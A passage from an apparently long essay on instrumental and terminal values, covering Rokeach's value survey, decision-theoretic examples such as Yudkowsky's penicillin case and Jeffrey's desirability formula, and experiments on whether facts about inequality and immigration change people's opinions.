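The fourth experiment had a clearer result. Some participants had to look for exceptions to only half of their items. Absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% for those items and hardly changed for the others. Altogether, people tried to think of exceptions to 51 absolute answers. They gave up 17 of them, found an exception to another 16 but kept the answer anyway, and couldn't think of an exception to the remaining 18.

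So people sometimes abandon these claims when they think about them, but they keep many. In nine of the 17 cases where people gave up an absolute answer, the exception they had described was sacrificing some of a thing to save more of the same thing, such as one species to save several. Someone who values species for themselves might well make that choice. She would be giving up an absolute rule against causing extinctions, but that wouldn't show that she values species only as a means.

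Some people also had instrumental reasons for rejecting an action absolutely. In the second experiment, 50 people chose from a list of reasons for calling an action acceptable or unacceptable. For 38% of the actions, they said they could imagine no situation that would justify the action. For 9%, they said that justified exceptions exist but people can't recognise them, so it is best never to act that way. Baron and Leshner give the example of terrorism. Most terrorists think they are serving the greater good, and almost all of them have been wrong, so a person who cares only about consequences could reasonably adopt an absolute rule against it.

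### Do Rokeach's two lists help?

Rokeach's survey doesn't show which of a person's values are terminal, because it separates end-states from ways of behaving regardless of why the person wants them. Even by his own definitions, it is unclear how real the division is. Heath and Fogel reported in 1978 that people did not reliably recognise it when they sorted the items themselves.

Posner and Munson (1980), in *The Factorial Validity of a Modified Rokeach Value Survey*, reached a more favourable result. They asked students, parents, businessmen and members of the general public to rate the values instead of ranking them. They then looked for groups of items that people tended to rate alike, and found two distinct categories. This is compatible with Heath and Fogel's result, because people's ratings can follow a pattern they don't notice. The pattern may also partly reflect the wording, since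 people may respond differently to a list of conditions such as peace than to a list of personal qualities such as politeness.

Allen, Ng and Wilson (2002), in *A functional approach to instrumental and terminal values*, found that people who favoured Rokeach's instrumental values paid more attention to what products are useful for, while those who favoured his terminal values preferred what products symbolise. A second study found that people who favoured the instrumental values also had more practical attitudes to cars and sunglasses. This gives Rokeach's division some support, but a woman who thinks about boot space when she buys a car may still value honesty, which is on his instrumental list, for itself.

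A more basic difficulty is that people understand the items differently. In *Multiple interpretations of the Rokeach value survey*, Gibbins and Walker gave 71 people several interpretations of each of the 18 terminal values and asked which they had had in mind. For every value but one, the interpretations fell into more than one group. Two people who rank freedom first may therefore be thinking of different things, regardless of whether either wants it for itself.

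Shalom Schwartz started from Rokeach's lists. But by 1994 he had developed a theory that grouped values into ten types according to the motives behind them (de Wet et al., 2022). These types cut across Rokeach's division. Self-direction, for example, includes both terminal and instrumental items.

### How many values are mixed?

None of these studies measures what share of people's values is mixed. The nearest thing to a count comes from Royzman and colleagues' third study, where 42% of the 53 students chose the view that breaking a moral norm for fun is inherently wrong even if nobody is harmed. When the researchers asked these students for a further reason, 70.8% appealed to bad consequences in general.

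Perhaps these students object to breaking norms both in itself and for its consequences. But they may have used "inherently" loosely, and care about norms only because society would go badly without them, which is closer to how Royzman and colleagues read the result. Or they may have given a further reason only because someone asked. In any case, we can't infer much about how people value friendship or health from a few students' views about moral norms.

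In a better study, researchers could ask people what they value, then ask them to imagine each thing with all its benefits removed at once, including any protection from risk. They would have to check that people believed the scenario. They would also have to ask whether the benefits matter to them, because Tom's case shows that a reason can be real without changing what a person does.

Even then, the result would depend on how the researchers counted. They could count privacy as one value, or they could count Nadia's wishes to keep her diary, her medical records and her bank balance private as three. She may value the privacy of her diary for its own sake, but the privacy of her bank balance only because of thieves. In that case, privacy is mixed if they count it as one value, but if they count three, the one about her bank balance is purely instrumental. They would also have to decide whether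 a faint liking for something is enough to make it a terminal value.

If "values" means everything a person wants, it is very unlikely that most values are mixed, because people want a great many things only as means to something else. On an ordinary day Nadia may want a phone charger, a parking space and a signature on a form, and she would gladly do without all of them if she could get the results some other way.

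The claim is much more plausible for the broad things people say matter in life. The philosopher William Frankena's long 1973 list of things that might be good in themselves, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes health, knowledge, friendship, freedom, peace, beauty and a good reputation. Nearly everything on the list is also useful, and most people know and care that it is. Someone who wants health for its own sake usually also wants it so that they can work.

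Still, a person can know that something is useful without valuing it for that reason. A father may know that his daughter could look after him when he is old, and this may play no part in his love for her. It is reasonable to think that most of the broad things people value for their own sake are things they also value for their effects, but the case rests on familiar examples, and the studies above don't provide a way to estimate a percentage.

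## In what ways do values depend on factual beliefs?

Whether people want something as a means depends on what they believe it will bring about. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, makes this easier to see because it uses separate numbers for what people want and what they believe.

### Penicillin

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, considers a man whose sister has pneumonia. He can give her penicillin or not, and she will either live or die. Her living has a utility of 1 for him and her dying has a utility of 0. He thinks she has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it. The expected utility of each act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are if he does it:

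- With penicillin: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9
- Without penicillin: (0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 0) = 0.3

So he should give her the penicillin. The calculation assigns no utility to penicillin itself, and giving it is better only because it makes her more likely to recover. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure, he would love her just as much and would try just as hard to keep it away from her.

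Acts lead directly to outcomes in this model, so strictly speaking it contains no instrumental values. They appear when we describe the steps in between. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone puts his car keys in his pocket because he wants to drive to a supermarket for chocolate. Then he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. Because of this one new belief, driving, getting into the car and carrying the keys all lose their instrumental value.

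Yudkowsky regards instrumental values as shortcuts in planning. Someone who needs the car to reach the shops and buy chocolate can aim at getting into the car without working out the whole plan again each time. But he should abandon the shortcut when it no longer helps him get the chocolate. He would not rip off the car door with a steam shovel, for example, even though that would get him into the car.

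People can act only on what they believe, but they can want more than to believe that things are going well. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who claims that a mother helps her son only because believing he is well makes her happy. But a mother may push her son out of the path of a truck and die doing it, which won't make her happy. The philosopher might reply that the choice must have felt important to her, but that reply is about the feeling that led her to act, not the outcome she wanted, which was for her son to live.

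### When honesty stops paying

Penicillin is purely a means, but the same method works for a mixed value. Suppose Elena has made a mistake at work and must decide whether to tell her boss the truth. Telling the truth has a utility of 3 for her in itself, and having his trust afterwards has a utility of 10. Let *p* be the chance that he trusts her if she tells the truth, and *q* the chance that he trusts her if she lies. The expected utility of telling the truth is 3 + 10*p*, and the expected utility of lying is 10*q*, so the advantage of truth is:

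3 + 10(*p* − *q*)

The 3 is what honesty is worth to her in itself, and the rest is what it is worth as a means.

| What Elena believes about her boss | *p* | *q* | Truth | Lie | Advantage of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He usually catches people who lie | 0.8 | 0.2 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| He slightly prefers people who never seem to make mistakes | 0.4 | 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| He distrusts anyone who admits a mistake, and rarely catches a lie | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6 | 7 | −1 |

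With the second set of beliefs, Elena thinks honesty will slightly reduce her chance of gaining his trust. If she valued honesty only as a means, she would lie, but she tells the truth because she also values it for itself. With the third set, she prefers to lie. Her utilities are the same in every case. She assigns 13 to being honest and having his trust, 3 to being honest without it, 10 to lying and having it, and 0 to lying without it.

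We could add the two values because we assumed that trust is worth 10 to Elena however she gets it. But she may care less about trust she doesn't deserve. Suppose trust won by a lie is worth only 4 to her. With the third set of beliefs, the advantage of telling the truth is then 3 + (10 × 0.3) − (4 × 0.7), which is 3.2, so she tells the truth after all. Honesty is now worth 9 to her if her boss trusts her and 3 if he doesn't. So even the value she places on honesty apart from its effects depends on how likely she thinks he is to trust her.

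A colleague who sees Elena start to lie can't tell whether she has changed her mind about her boss or stopped caring about honesty. In the simpler version, the advantage of truth would also be −1 if she placed no value on honesty in itself and thought lying raised her chance of gaining his trust by only 0.1. Richard Bradley's dissertation, *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997), treats this as a general problem, because people's behaviour does not determine what they believe and what they want. Bradley was working with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which even a person's preferences do not determine a single set of probabilities (Steele and Stefánsson, *Notes to Decision Theory*, 2020).

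### Jeffrey's formula

Jeffrey proposed a general formula for how much a person wants something to be true. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, gives it for two possibilities, A and B, that cannot both be true:

Des(A or B) = Des(A) × P(A | A or B) + Des(B) × P(B | A or B)

"Des" is short for desirability, and P(A | A or B) is the probability of A, given that one of the two is true. So how much a person wants something is an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Elena's boss may or may not trust her if she tells the truth, so telling the truth is worth 13*p* + 3(1 − *p*) to her, or 3 + 10*p*, as before.

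The formula also applies to things people want for their own sake. The woman on the bus to the hospital, for example, wanted her brother not to be lonely. But he might stop being lonely because he has made friends on the ward, or because the nurses have sedated him so heavily that he no longer notices whether anyone is there. Suppose the first is worth 10 to her and the second −5. If she hears that he is no longer lonely and is 90% sure that he has made friends, the news is worth 8.5 to her. If she is only 20% sure, it is worth −2.

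Schwarz suggests removing the effect of a person's beliefs by looking at possibilities that are as specific as they can be. A complete outcome would settle everything the woman cares about, including how her brother stopped being lonely and what happens to him next. It could then be true in only one way, so there would be nothing to average. Only values for complete outcomes are therefore independent of a person's beliefs.

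By this standard, "sister lives" in Yudkowsky's example is an incomplete outcome. He says he would not give his sister the penicillin if saving her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. He treats her recovery followed by the end of the world as a single outcome with its own utility. This is the right solution, but it means a utility of 1 for "sister lives" depends on the belief that nothing like this will happen.

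People rarely hold values about complete outcomes, because they would have to consider far too much. Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015) stresses that real people have limited abilities and are uncertain about many things. Most decision theorists do not expect anyone to have compared everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, they follow Jeffrey in asking only that a person *could* fill the gaps in her preferences without becoming inconsistent, as she would be if she preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

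People can still have terminal values. In the simpler version of Elena's case, honesty adds 3 to every outcome that includes it, whatever she believes about her boss. The woman at the hospital may think that any outcome is better if her brother isn't lonely, even one that is bad overall because he is heavily sedated. Her terminal value then stays the same whatever she believes, but how much she hopes to hear that he is no longer lonely depends on her beliefs.

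### Judgments that no fact could change

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen drew a related distinction in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967). He calls a value judgment "basic" for a person if no conceivable change in her factual beliefs would make her revise it, and "non-basic" otherwise. For example, a woman may think that a country is better off when its national income rises. Sen would ask whether she would still think so if the poor had become poorer and the rich much richer. If she wouldn't, her judgment is non-basic.

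We can sometimes trace a non-basic judgment back to the judgment it depends on. A man may think the government should not let the money supply grow faster than national output, because he believes doing so causes inflation. If an economist disputes that belief, the man may fall back on the judgment that the government should not do anything that leads to inflation. We can then ask what he thinks inflation does, and keep asking such questions, perhaps until we reach a basic judgment. Sen points out that someone with only basic judgments could answer moral questions without knowing any facts, and that such people are rare.

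However, nobody can demonstrate that a judgment is basic, because that would mean checking it in every conceivable circumstance, although a single counterexample can show that it is non-basic. Suppose a pacifist says that killing is wrong whatever the facts. She has thought about war and self-defence, but perhaps not about a man trapped in a burning car who begs a policeman to shoot him. Even if she still says that killing is wrong, there will always be another case she hasn't considered. Asking her whether the judgment is basic doesn't help, because she doesn't know how she would respond to every case.

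Sen used this argument against the economist Lionel Robbins, who had said that a disagreement about ends is "a case of thy blood or mine". Robbins's example was whether it is moral to charge interest on loans. Sen asked how Robbins could be sure that either side's judgment is basic. A woman may condemn interest because she believes it ruins poor borrowers, and change her mind if she learns that they do worse without loans. Putnam (2004) discusses Sen's paper in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* and concludes that in any important disagreement about values, it is risky to assume that the facts are irrelevant.

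Even if the argument is right, some people may have basic judgments. A judgment that one complete outcome is better than another is a good candidate, since there is nothing more to learn about the outcomes themselves. But a person might come to doubt that judgment because of something she learned about herself.

Revising a judgment also differs from acting against it. A man may buy one coat because it is cheaper while still thinking another is nicer. Sen would call his judgment non-compulsive, because it gives him a reason to choose the nicer coat but other reasons can outweigh it.

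In *Science and Human Values* (1960), the philosopher of science Carl Hempel argues that scientists can test some value judgments but not others. He imagines research showing that strict parenting makes children anxious and stunts their creativity, while permissive parenting does not. This would support the judgment that permissive parenting is better *if* we want our children to be happy and creative. Hempel calls this kind of judgment instrumental, and scientists can test it because it amounts to a claim about what leads to what. But the judgment that we ought to want happy and creative children has no "if". Hempel calls it categorical and thinks no observation could confirm or refute it.

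He illustrates this with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being who knows the exact state of the universe and all the laws of nature, and so can work out the whole future. The demon could describe everything that would follow from each of our options, but we would still have to decide which future was best. It could predict whether Elena's boss would trust her, but that would not settle how much honesty should matter to her.

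Hempel adds that people also need values to choose a rule for making decisions. So far, Elena has chosen the act with the higher expected utility. A very cautious person might instead choose the act whose worst possible result is least bad. In the simpler version, the worst result of telling the truth is worth 3 to Elena and the worst result of lying is worth 0. Under this rule, she would tell the truth even if she held the third set of beliefs.

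A categorical judgment can still be non-basic. "Killing is evil" is categorical, but someone may give it up after learning how much some dying patients suffer. Hempel thinks that new information can change even our basic valuations. If we found that we could achieve a cherished goal only with serious side effects, we might well value it less, even though the discovery would not refute our earlier valuation. In his view, we need to accept some value judgments without further justification to decide anything, but we can always reconsider them later.

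### Facts that a value presupposes

Jeffrey's formula averages over everything that might be true, which includes much more than the effects of the thing a person wants. So her beliefs can affect how much she wants something even if she doesn't want it as a means.

The admirer who treasures Princess Diana's dress believes that Diana owned it. Suppose that keeping the dress is worth 50 to her if it was Diana's and 2 if it wasn't. While she is 90% sure that it was, the dress is worth 45.2 to her. Then a historian finds evidence that it is a copy, her confidence falls to 10%, and the dress is worth only 6.8. Only her confidence has changed. The dress would still be worth 50 to her if it was Diana's and 2 if it wasn't, and she has learned nothing about what it will do for her. *Conditional desirability* extends Jeffrey's theory to cases like this by measuring how much a person wants something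 on the supposition that some condition holds.

Friendship can depend on a fact in the same way. George has been friends with Paul for years and enjoys his company for its own sake. Then he discovers that his aunt has been paying Paul to visit him. Paul is as funny as ever and would be happy to keep coming, but George no longer wants him to. George had taken Paul's sincerity for granted when he valued the friendship, rather than hoping to get it out of the friendship.

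In one of Putnam's examples, the fact is about the person herself. Theresa is torn between a religious life and a sensual one, and it matters to her that she chooses freely. If somebody else picked a life for her, she would get nothing she could value, even if it was the life she would have chosen.

*Value Theory* (Hurka, 2014) discusses the claim that pleasure is good only when the person who feels it is morally virtuous. Someone who accepts this claim would be less glad about a stranger's pleasure after learning that he was a villain.

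Religious values can depend on belief in more than one way. A man who rests on the Sabbath because he believes God commands it may rest as a means of avoiding punishment. Or he may think that God's command makes resting worthwhile whatever the consequences. If he loses his faith, he loses his reason to rest in either case. Hempel points out that showing that a moral code is in the Bible or the Koran doesn't justify it unless we also accept that people ought to follow that book. So the man could also change his values without changing his factual beliefs, if he kept his faith but stopped thinking that he ought to obey God.

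It is not always clear whether a belief is factual. A son admires his father for his courage in battle, until one of his father's old comrades tells him that his father was merely reckless and put everyone in danger. Putnam argues that nobody can split a word like "courageous" into a neutral description and an evaluation, because telling courage from rashness requires an evaluative point of view. If he is right, the son has learned something that is partly about facts and partly about values. This makes the boundary of "factual belief" vague, but many cases are clear, and a belief about who once owned a dress is factual.

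### Beliefs about where a value came from

People also have beliefs about how they came to value something. Hempel thinks we absorb most of our values from our families, friends, workplaces and churches, and seldom question them seriously. Studying how people acquire their values can make us less dogmatic, he says, because we learn about alternatives that our own group has never considered, but it cannot show that any of those values are correct.

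Putnam quotes Sen as saying that people who have been poor for a long time often try to take pleasure in small mercies and reduce their desires to what seems realistic. Suppose Amina has never learned to read and has always thought that reading doesn't matter for someone like her. Her sister reminds her that as a girl she longed to go to school, and stopped talking about it only when it became clear that their parents could not afford it. Amina may then find that she does want to read, although she has learned nothing new about reading or what it would do for her.

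A belief about where a value came from doesn't always change the value. Parents may accept that natural selection explains why they love their children and love them no less. Amina's discovery matters because she had taken her lack of interest as a sign that reading wasn't worth much to her, and she no longer trusts that sign. But the discovery doesn't prove that reading is worthwhile, and after thinking again she may decide that she would still rather spend her evenings singing.

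This kind of dependence does not fit easily into the expected-utility model. Only the admirer's probabilities changed, but Amina's utilities seem to have changed. We could avoid this conclusion by supposing she always preferred outcomes in which hardship had not shaped her desires, but it would be odd to attribute that preference to her if the idea had never crossed her mind.

### Does only the application change?

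A critic may object that these people's values don't change, only how they apply them. On this view, the man always wanted his sister to live, and Elena always cared about honesty and trust to the same degree. Diana's admirer always valued things that had belonged to Diana, and the historian only gave her reason to think that this dress was not one of them.

The critic is right that something often stays the same, and it is worth looking for. Yudkowsky gives the example of two people who both want less crime but argue about banning guns, because one thinks a ban would reduce crime and the other thinks it would increase it. In the heat of the argument, each may decide that the other is a sociopath. He adds that wanting less crime is itself instrumental, because people want it for the sake of human lives and happiness. But he doesn't think every moral dispute is like this. In his view, people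 who disagree about female circumcision are not just disagreeing about how best to treat women fairly.

However, instrumental values are values too. A man who values penicillin as a treatment for his sister will stop valuing it if he comes to believe it is poison, although he will value his sister as much as before. So the critic's claim can only be about terminal values.

Even then, it is less convincing for the dress. If the admirer had valued the dress only as something of Diana's, she should be about as happy with another of Diana's dresses. But she may love this one and have no interest in the rest. George, too, was fond of Paul himself and wasn't just looking for a sincere friend when he mistook Paul for one.

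The critic could say instead that the admirer values this particular dress on condition that it was Diana's, and that she still does. But whatever a person wants after learning something new, we can say that she always wanted it on condition that the facts were as she now believes. To cover every case, we would need to list what she would want in all conceivable circumstances. That list might never change, but only because we had already included every possible change in it.

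People don't have such lists in their heads. When the pacifist first hears about the man in the burning car, she may still have to make up her mind about what the policeman should do. It would be misleading to say that she is only applying a value she already had.

The critic's claim is most plausible if only rankings of complete outcomes count as values, since learning which outcome is likely need not change how good any of them would be. But people usually use "values" to mean things like honesty, friendship and economic growth, which can lead to different outcomes. Suppose a politician has spent her career trying to raise national income, and then learns that the poor have been getting poorer. She may say that she only ever wanted growth because it would benefit everyone. Perhaps she did, but if she had never asked who gained from growth, she may have only now begun to care about that.

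## Do values and moral disagreements change when people learn new facts?

If a value rests on a factual belief, it should change when people correct that belief. Economists and political scientists have tested this by telling people facts about inequality or immigration and then asking for their opinions. People usually change their beliefs more than their policy opinions.

Their opinions may still depend on facts. Suppose a pollster asks Karen whether her country should admit more immigrants. To her, this would be worth 4 if wages held up and −6 if wages fell. If *p* is the chance that wages would fall, admitting more immigrants is worth 4 − 10*p* to her. At first she thinks the chance is 0.9, which makes it worth −5, so she is against it. Then an economist persuades her that the chance is only 0.6. This raises the value to −2, so she objects less strongly but still says no. She would say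 yes only if she thought the chance was below 0.4. Learning that fewer immigrants live in the country than she thought would give her no reason to change her mind, unless it affected what she expects to happen to wages.

### Inequality and the estate tax

For the main experiment in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues recruited about 4,000 Americans online. Half answered questions about inequality and policy right away. The other half first saw how their household's income compared with everyone else's, and what they would be earning if all incomes had grown at the same rate since 1980. This group also learned that the American economy had grown faster in periods when top tax rates were high, and that only the largest 0.1% of estates pay the estate tax, a tax on what people leave when they die.

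| Answer | Without the information | Change with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality has increased since 1980 | 74% | +12 points |
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 29% | +10 points |
| The government should raise taxes on millionaires | 74% | +5 points |
| The government should raise the minimum wage | 69% | +3 points |
| The government should raise the estate tax | 17% | +36 points |

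The first answer is a factual belief and the last three are opinions about policy. The second is a value judgment, but people can change it without changing what they value for its own sake. Someone who has always disliked inequality may call it more serious after learning there is more of it. None of the questions was about whether people want equality for its own sake, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's terminal values changed.

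Most opinions about policy hardly changed. On average, the tax rate people wanted for the richest 1% was less than one percentage point higher among those who had seen the information, whereas liberals and conservatives differed by about ten points. Kuziemko and colleagues suggest that distrust of government was part of the reason. Over 89% of respondents agreed that politicians in Washington work to enrich themselves and their biggest donors. Someone who thinks this may be appalled by inequality and still not want to send the government more money.

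They tested this explanation in a further experiment. They asked some people about lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout, which lowered their trust in government without changing how much inequality they perceived. These people then gave less support to nearly every programme for the poor. In another experiment, people saw what poor families actually receive from food stamps and the minimum wage, and became more willing to support most such measures. We would expect both results if people value these policies as means and need to believe that they work.

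The estate tax was the exception. Many respondents had greatly overestimated how many families pay it, and learning the true figure removed an obvious reason for opposing it. The increase in support was twice as large as the gap between liberals and conservatives, and it was still there a month later. A drier presentation of the same information raised support by only about half. People who had seen the full version were only 6 points more likely to say they would petition a senator to raise the tax, so some may not have held their new opinion very strongly.

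### How many immigrants are there?

People in rich countries greatly overestimate the number of immigrants. Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva (2023), in *Immigration and Redistribution*, surveyed 22,506 people in France, Germany, Italy, Sweden, Britain and the United States. On average, Americans thought that legal immigrants made up 36% of the population, but the true figure was 10%. Offering people money for accurate answers did not improve their guesses.

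Telling Americans how many immigrants live in the country did not consistently make them more favourable to immigration, according to seven experiments that Hopkins, Sides and Citrin ran over 11 years. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019) reports the results, which Sides also describes on the political science website Good Authority. The researchers typically told some people that about 12 in every 100 people in the country were born abroad, and then asked for their views. In one experiment, people's estimates fell by six points if they simply saw the figure, and by 11 points if they guessed first and the researchers then corrected them.

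A single experiment could have been very misleading. In an earlier draft of their 2016 paper, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin described four of their surveys, which used a five-point scale on which 5 means that the country should admit far fewer immigrants. In 2006, people whose guesses about the number of immigrants were corrected scored 0.24 higher than people who had only guessed. In 2008, people who read the correct figure scored 0.29 lower. The researchers ran two more surveys in 2010 to test whether people resent being corrected, but saw no clear pattern. Even people who had greatly overestimated the number of immigrants did not respond differently from the rest.

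In a survey by Alesina and colleagues, people who gave high estimates of the number of immigrants were no more opposed to immigration than people who gave low ones. But people who thought immigrants take advantage of the welfare system were much more opposed. So most people's opposition to immigration may never have depended on the number of immigrants.

The researchers also showed some respondents one of three short videos. The first gave the true share of immigrants in their country, and the second showed where those immigrants came from. The third followed a day in the life of an immigrant who works long hours and studies at night, and included no statistics.

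After the first video, people still overestimated the share of immigrants, but by an average of 12 percentage points instead of 17. Their support for immigration rose by about 4% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The story of the hard-working immigrant raised support by more, but still only by 7% of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move someone with average views past three in every hundred other people. The story also reduced the proportion who blamed immigrants' poverty on lack of effort from 36% to 31%. When the researchers questioned some of the Americans again one to two weeks later, the story still affected their beliefs, but the true number no longer did.

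None of the videos clearly increased support for redistribution in general. This may be partly because reassuring facts about immigrants also remind people of immigration. In the same survey, putting the questions about immigrants first made people want lower taxes on the rich and promise less to charity from a prize they might win.

### Choosing a fact that matters

The economists Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth corrected a belief that seems to matter more. They told Americans about research in which low-skilled immigration had not harmed workers' prospects. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reports that these people became more optimistic about the effect on the labour market, by 17% of a standard deviation, and more favourable to low-skilled immigration, by 14% of a standard deviation. We would expect roughly this result if many people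 want fewer immigrants because they fear for jobs and wages. However, learning about the research might also have changed other beliefs, such as whether economists approve of immigration.

Results like this are unusual. Haaland and colleagues reviewed such experiments and report that attitudes and behaviour typically change much less than beliefs, and that researchers often find no effect on attitudes. The changes in belief also usually fade, and in several studies about half the effect was gone within a few months. But corrections rarely make people's beliefs less accurate.

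A small average effect can also hide differences between people. In a 2018 experiment, Alesina, Stantcheva and Edoardo Teso made people more pessimistic about whether poor children can get ahead. On average, this hardly changed opinions about policy. But left-wing respondents, who thought redistribution would help, became more supportive of it, while right-wing respondents, who were more likely to see government as part of the problem, did not.

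Other researchers have changed people's views with facts other than the number of immigrants. Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020), in *Does Information Change Attitudes Towards Immigrants*, gave Americans facts about five characteristics of immigrants, and support for immigration rose among Republicans. Kustov and Landgrave (2023), in *Informing Voters About Immigration Policy Fosters Pro-immigration Views*, told people how hard it is to move to the United States legally, and this also raised support. Someone who objects only to people skipping the legal process may well change her mind when she learns that most of them have no legal way to immigrate.

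A recent experiment is harder to explain this way. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, corrected Americans' beliefs about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare. Attitudes changed very little, even though beliefs of this kind were the best predictor of opposition to immigration in Alesina and colleagues' survey. In their subtitle, Rovelo and colleagues attribute this to "motivated reasoning and shifting goalposts". A man who has always complained that immigrants live on benefits might accept that he was wrong and then say that the real problem is crime. Perhaps he had two reasons all along, or perhaps he disliked immigration first and looked for reasons afterwards.

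### When moral views come first

Psychologists have good evidence that moral views can shape factual beliefs. In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) asked people whether certain acts were wrong regardless of their consequences, and what consequences they expected. They used imaginary cases, such as sacrificing one person to save several others, and real issues such as capital punishment. One of the three studies had 1,567 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*. The more wrong people thought an act was in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do.

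We can't tell from this pattern alone whether the moral view or the factual belief came first, since people who believe that executions save no lives may come to think of them as simply wrong. So in the last study, Liu and Ditto gave people essays arguing that capital punishment is moral or immoral in itself. The essays contained no information about its benefits or harms, yet people's beliefs about those benefits and harms shifted to match the essay they had read.

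Cusimano and Lombrozo (2021), in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, found that many people think moral considerations can justify believing things that the evidence doesn't support. For example, if the evidence suggests that your friend has committed a crime, loyalty may seem a good reason to believe he is innocent. Someone who thinks this way will not feel she has made a mistake when a researcher shows her the evidence.

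If people adjust their beliefs to fit their morals, we can't infer that an opinion rests on a belief just because the two usually go together. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that some people give high estimates of the number of immigrants because they already dislike immigration. If they're right, correcting those estimates wouldn't reduce the dislike. People fitting their beliefs to their morals would also help explain why Ellsworth and Ross's respondents endorsed nearly every argument on their own side of the death penalty debate.

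The consequences may still matter to these people. A woman who opposed torture only because it is wrong in itself could readily admit that it sometimes works. If she also cares about the lives it might save, she would rather believe that it never works, because otherwise she would have to accept that following her principle lets some people die. *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, describes people as denying that moral questions are complex and shaping their factual beliefs to agree with their moral intuitions. People have a motive to do this only if they care about the consequences as well as the principle.

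Moral views also don't always determine what people believe. Many people wanted to raise the estate tax after learning how few families pay it, which suggests that they hadn't overestimated the number only because they already opposed the tax. And when Alesina and colleagues asked about redistribution before immigration, this did not change what people believed about immigrants. Moral views probably have more influence on beliefs when people feel strongly about an issue, and few people feel as strongly about the estate tax as they do about executions.

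Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto use this kind of reasoning in *What Is Right Is Right* to explain why American liberals and conservatives disagree about facts as well as values. On their account, people first come to see an issue as a moral one, then find apparent facts to justify their view, and the people around them reinforce that view. Two people can then argue about whether the death penalty deters murder even though neither would change their view of the death penalty if they learned the answer.

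### Belief and attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. Two doctors who attribute a patient's illness to different diseases disagree in belief, and at least one of them is wrong. Two friends going out to dinner disagree in attitude if one wants a restaurant with music and the other can't stand it, even when they agree on every fact about the restaurants in town.

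In "The Nature of Ethical Disagreement" (1948), Stevenson argues that moral disputes usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. In his example, a union representative says the workers ought to have higher wages, and the company's representative disagrees. They may argue about facts such as the cost of living or the company's profits. Their dispute would end if they agreed about wages, even if they still disagreed about some of these facts. But if they agreed about all the facts and still wanted different wages, it would continue. So Stevenson thinks the disagreement in attitude makes it a moral dispute.

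Evidence can settle a moral dispute only to the extent that the two sides' attitudes differ because their beliefs differ. Stevenson thought this was often true but saw no guarantee of it. In a 1937 paper, he imagines two people arguing about whether to give public money to the unemployed. One is sympathetic by nature and the other is cold. They could know everything about the effects of the policy and still disagree. The same could happen if one were poor and out of work and the other rich.

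### What do economists disagree about?

In "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953), the economist Milton Friedman said that disinterested citizens in the West disagree about economic policy mainly because they make different predictions. He thought that progress in economics could in principle remove these disagreements, whereas differences in basic values are ones "about which men can ultimately only fight". In the debate over the minimum wage, for example, he said that both sides want everyone to earn a living wage, but supporters expect a legal minimum to reduce poverty, while opponents expect it to increase poverty by putting people out of work.

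In 1998, Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba published a survey of labour and public economists at 40 leading American universities. They asked the economists for their opinions of various policies and their best estimates of relevant quantities, such as how much a higher minimum wage would reduce teenage employment. They also asked about the economists' values, including how to balance efficiency against equality and how far individuals are responsible for themselves.

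The economists disagreed a good deal about policy, and their opinions were more closely related to their values than to their estimates of what policies would do. Those estimates also varied widely, so Friedman's defenders can't reply that these experts agreed on the facts and had only values left to argue about. Two economists might give very different estimates of a policy's effects and still both support it.

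However, the survey doesn't show that their disagreements were about terminal values. It asked for only a few estimates, and an economist may oppose a programme because of a belief it didn't ask about, such as that officials will run it badly. Her answer about individual responsibility may also depend on whether she thinks poor people could escape poverty by working harder, which is partly a factual question. Friedman, moreover, was talking about ordinary citizens, many of whom know much less than these economists and so may have more mistakes to correct.

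Nor is it clear that people whose basic values differ can only fight. Stevenson's two diners could take turns choosing the restaurant.

### Is it the same act?

In his 1939 article "Ethical Relativity?", the German psychologist Karl Duncker argued that people who seem to disagree about an act are often judging two different acts, because an act can have different meanings in different circumstances. He was disputing a common view that basic values differ between cultures, which many people base on anthropologists' descriptions of societies that approve of acts others condemn.

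One of Duncker's examples is lending money at interest. When most borrowers were poor people who needed money to live on, a lender who charged interest was profiting from their misery. Once people commonly borrowed to invest in a business, the lender was asking for a share of the profits. So people who condemned interest in the Middle Ages need not have disagreed in their basic values with people who accept it now. Robbins had used the same example to illustrate a disagreement about ends, but Duncker's account gives another reason to doubt that it is one.

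Another psychologist, Solomon Asch, later gave the example of societies in which children are said to have killed their parents before the parents grew old. Asch explains that these people believed we stay for ever in the state of health we die in. A son who believed this might kill his father out of love, to save him from being weak for ever.

Beliefs like this can explain a lot, but Duncker's claim is hard to test if we can always suppose there is a difference in meaning we haven't found. The American philosopher Richard Brandt looked for evidence by studying the moral views of the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona, and published his results in *Hopi Ethics* (1954).

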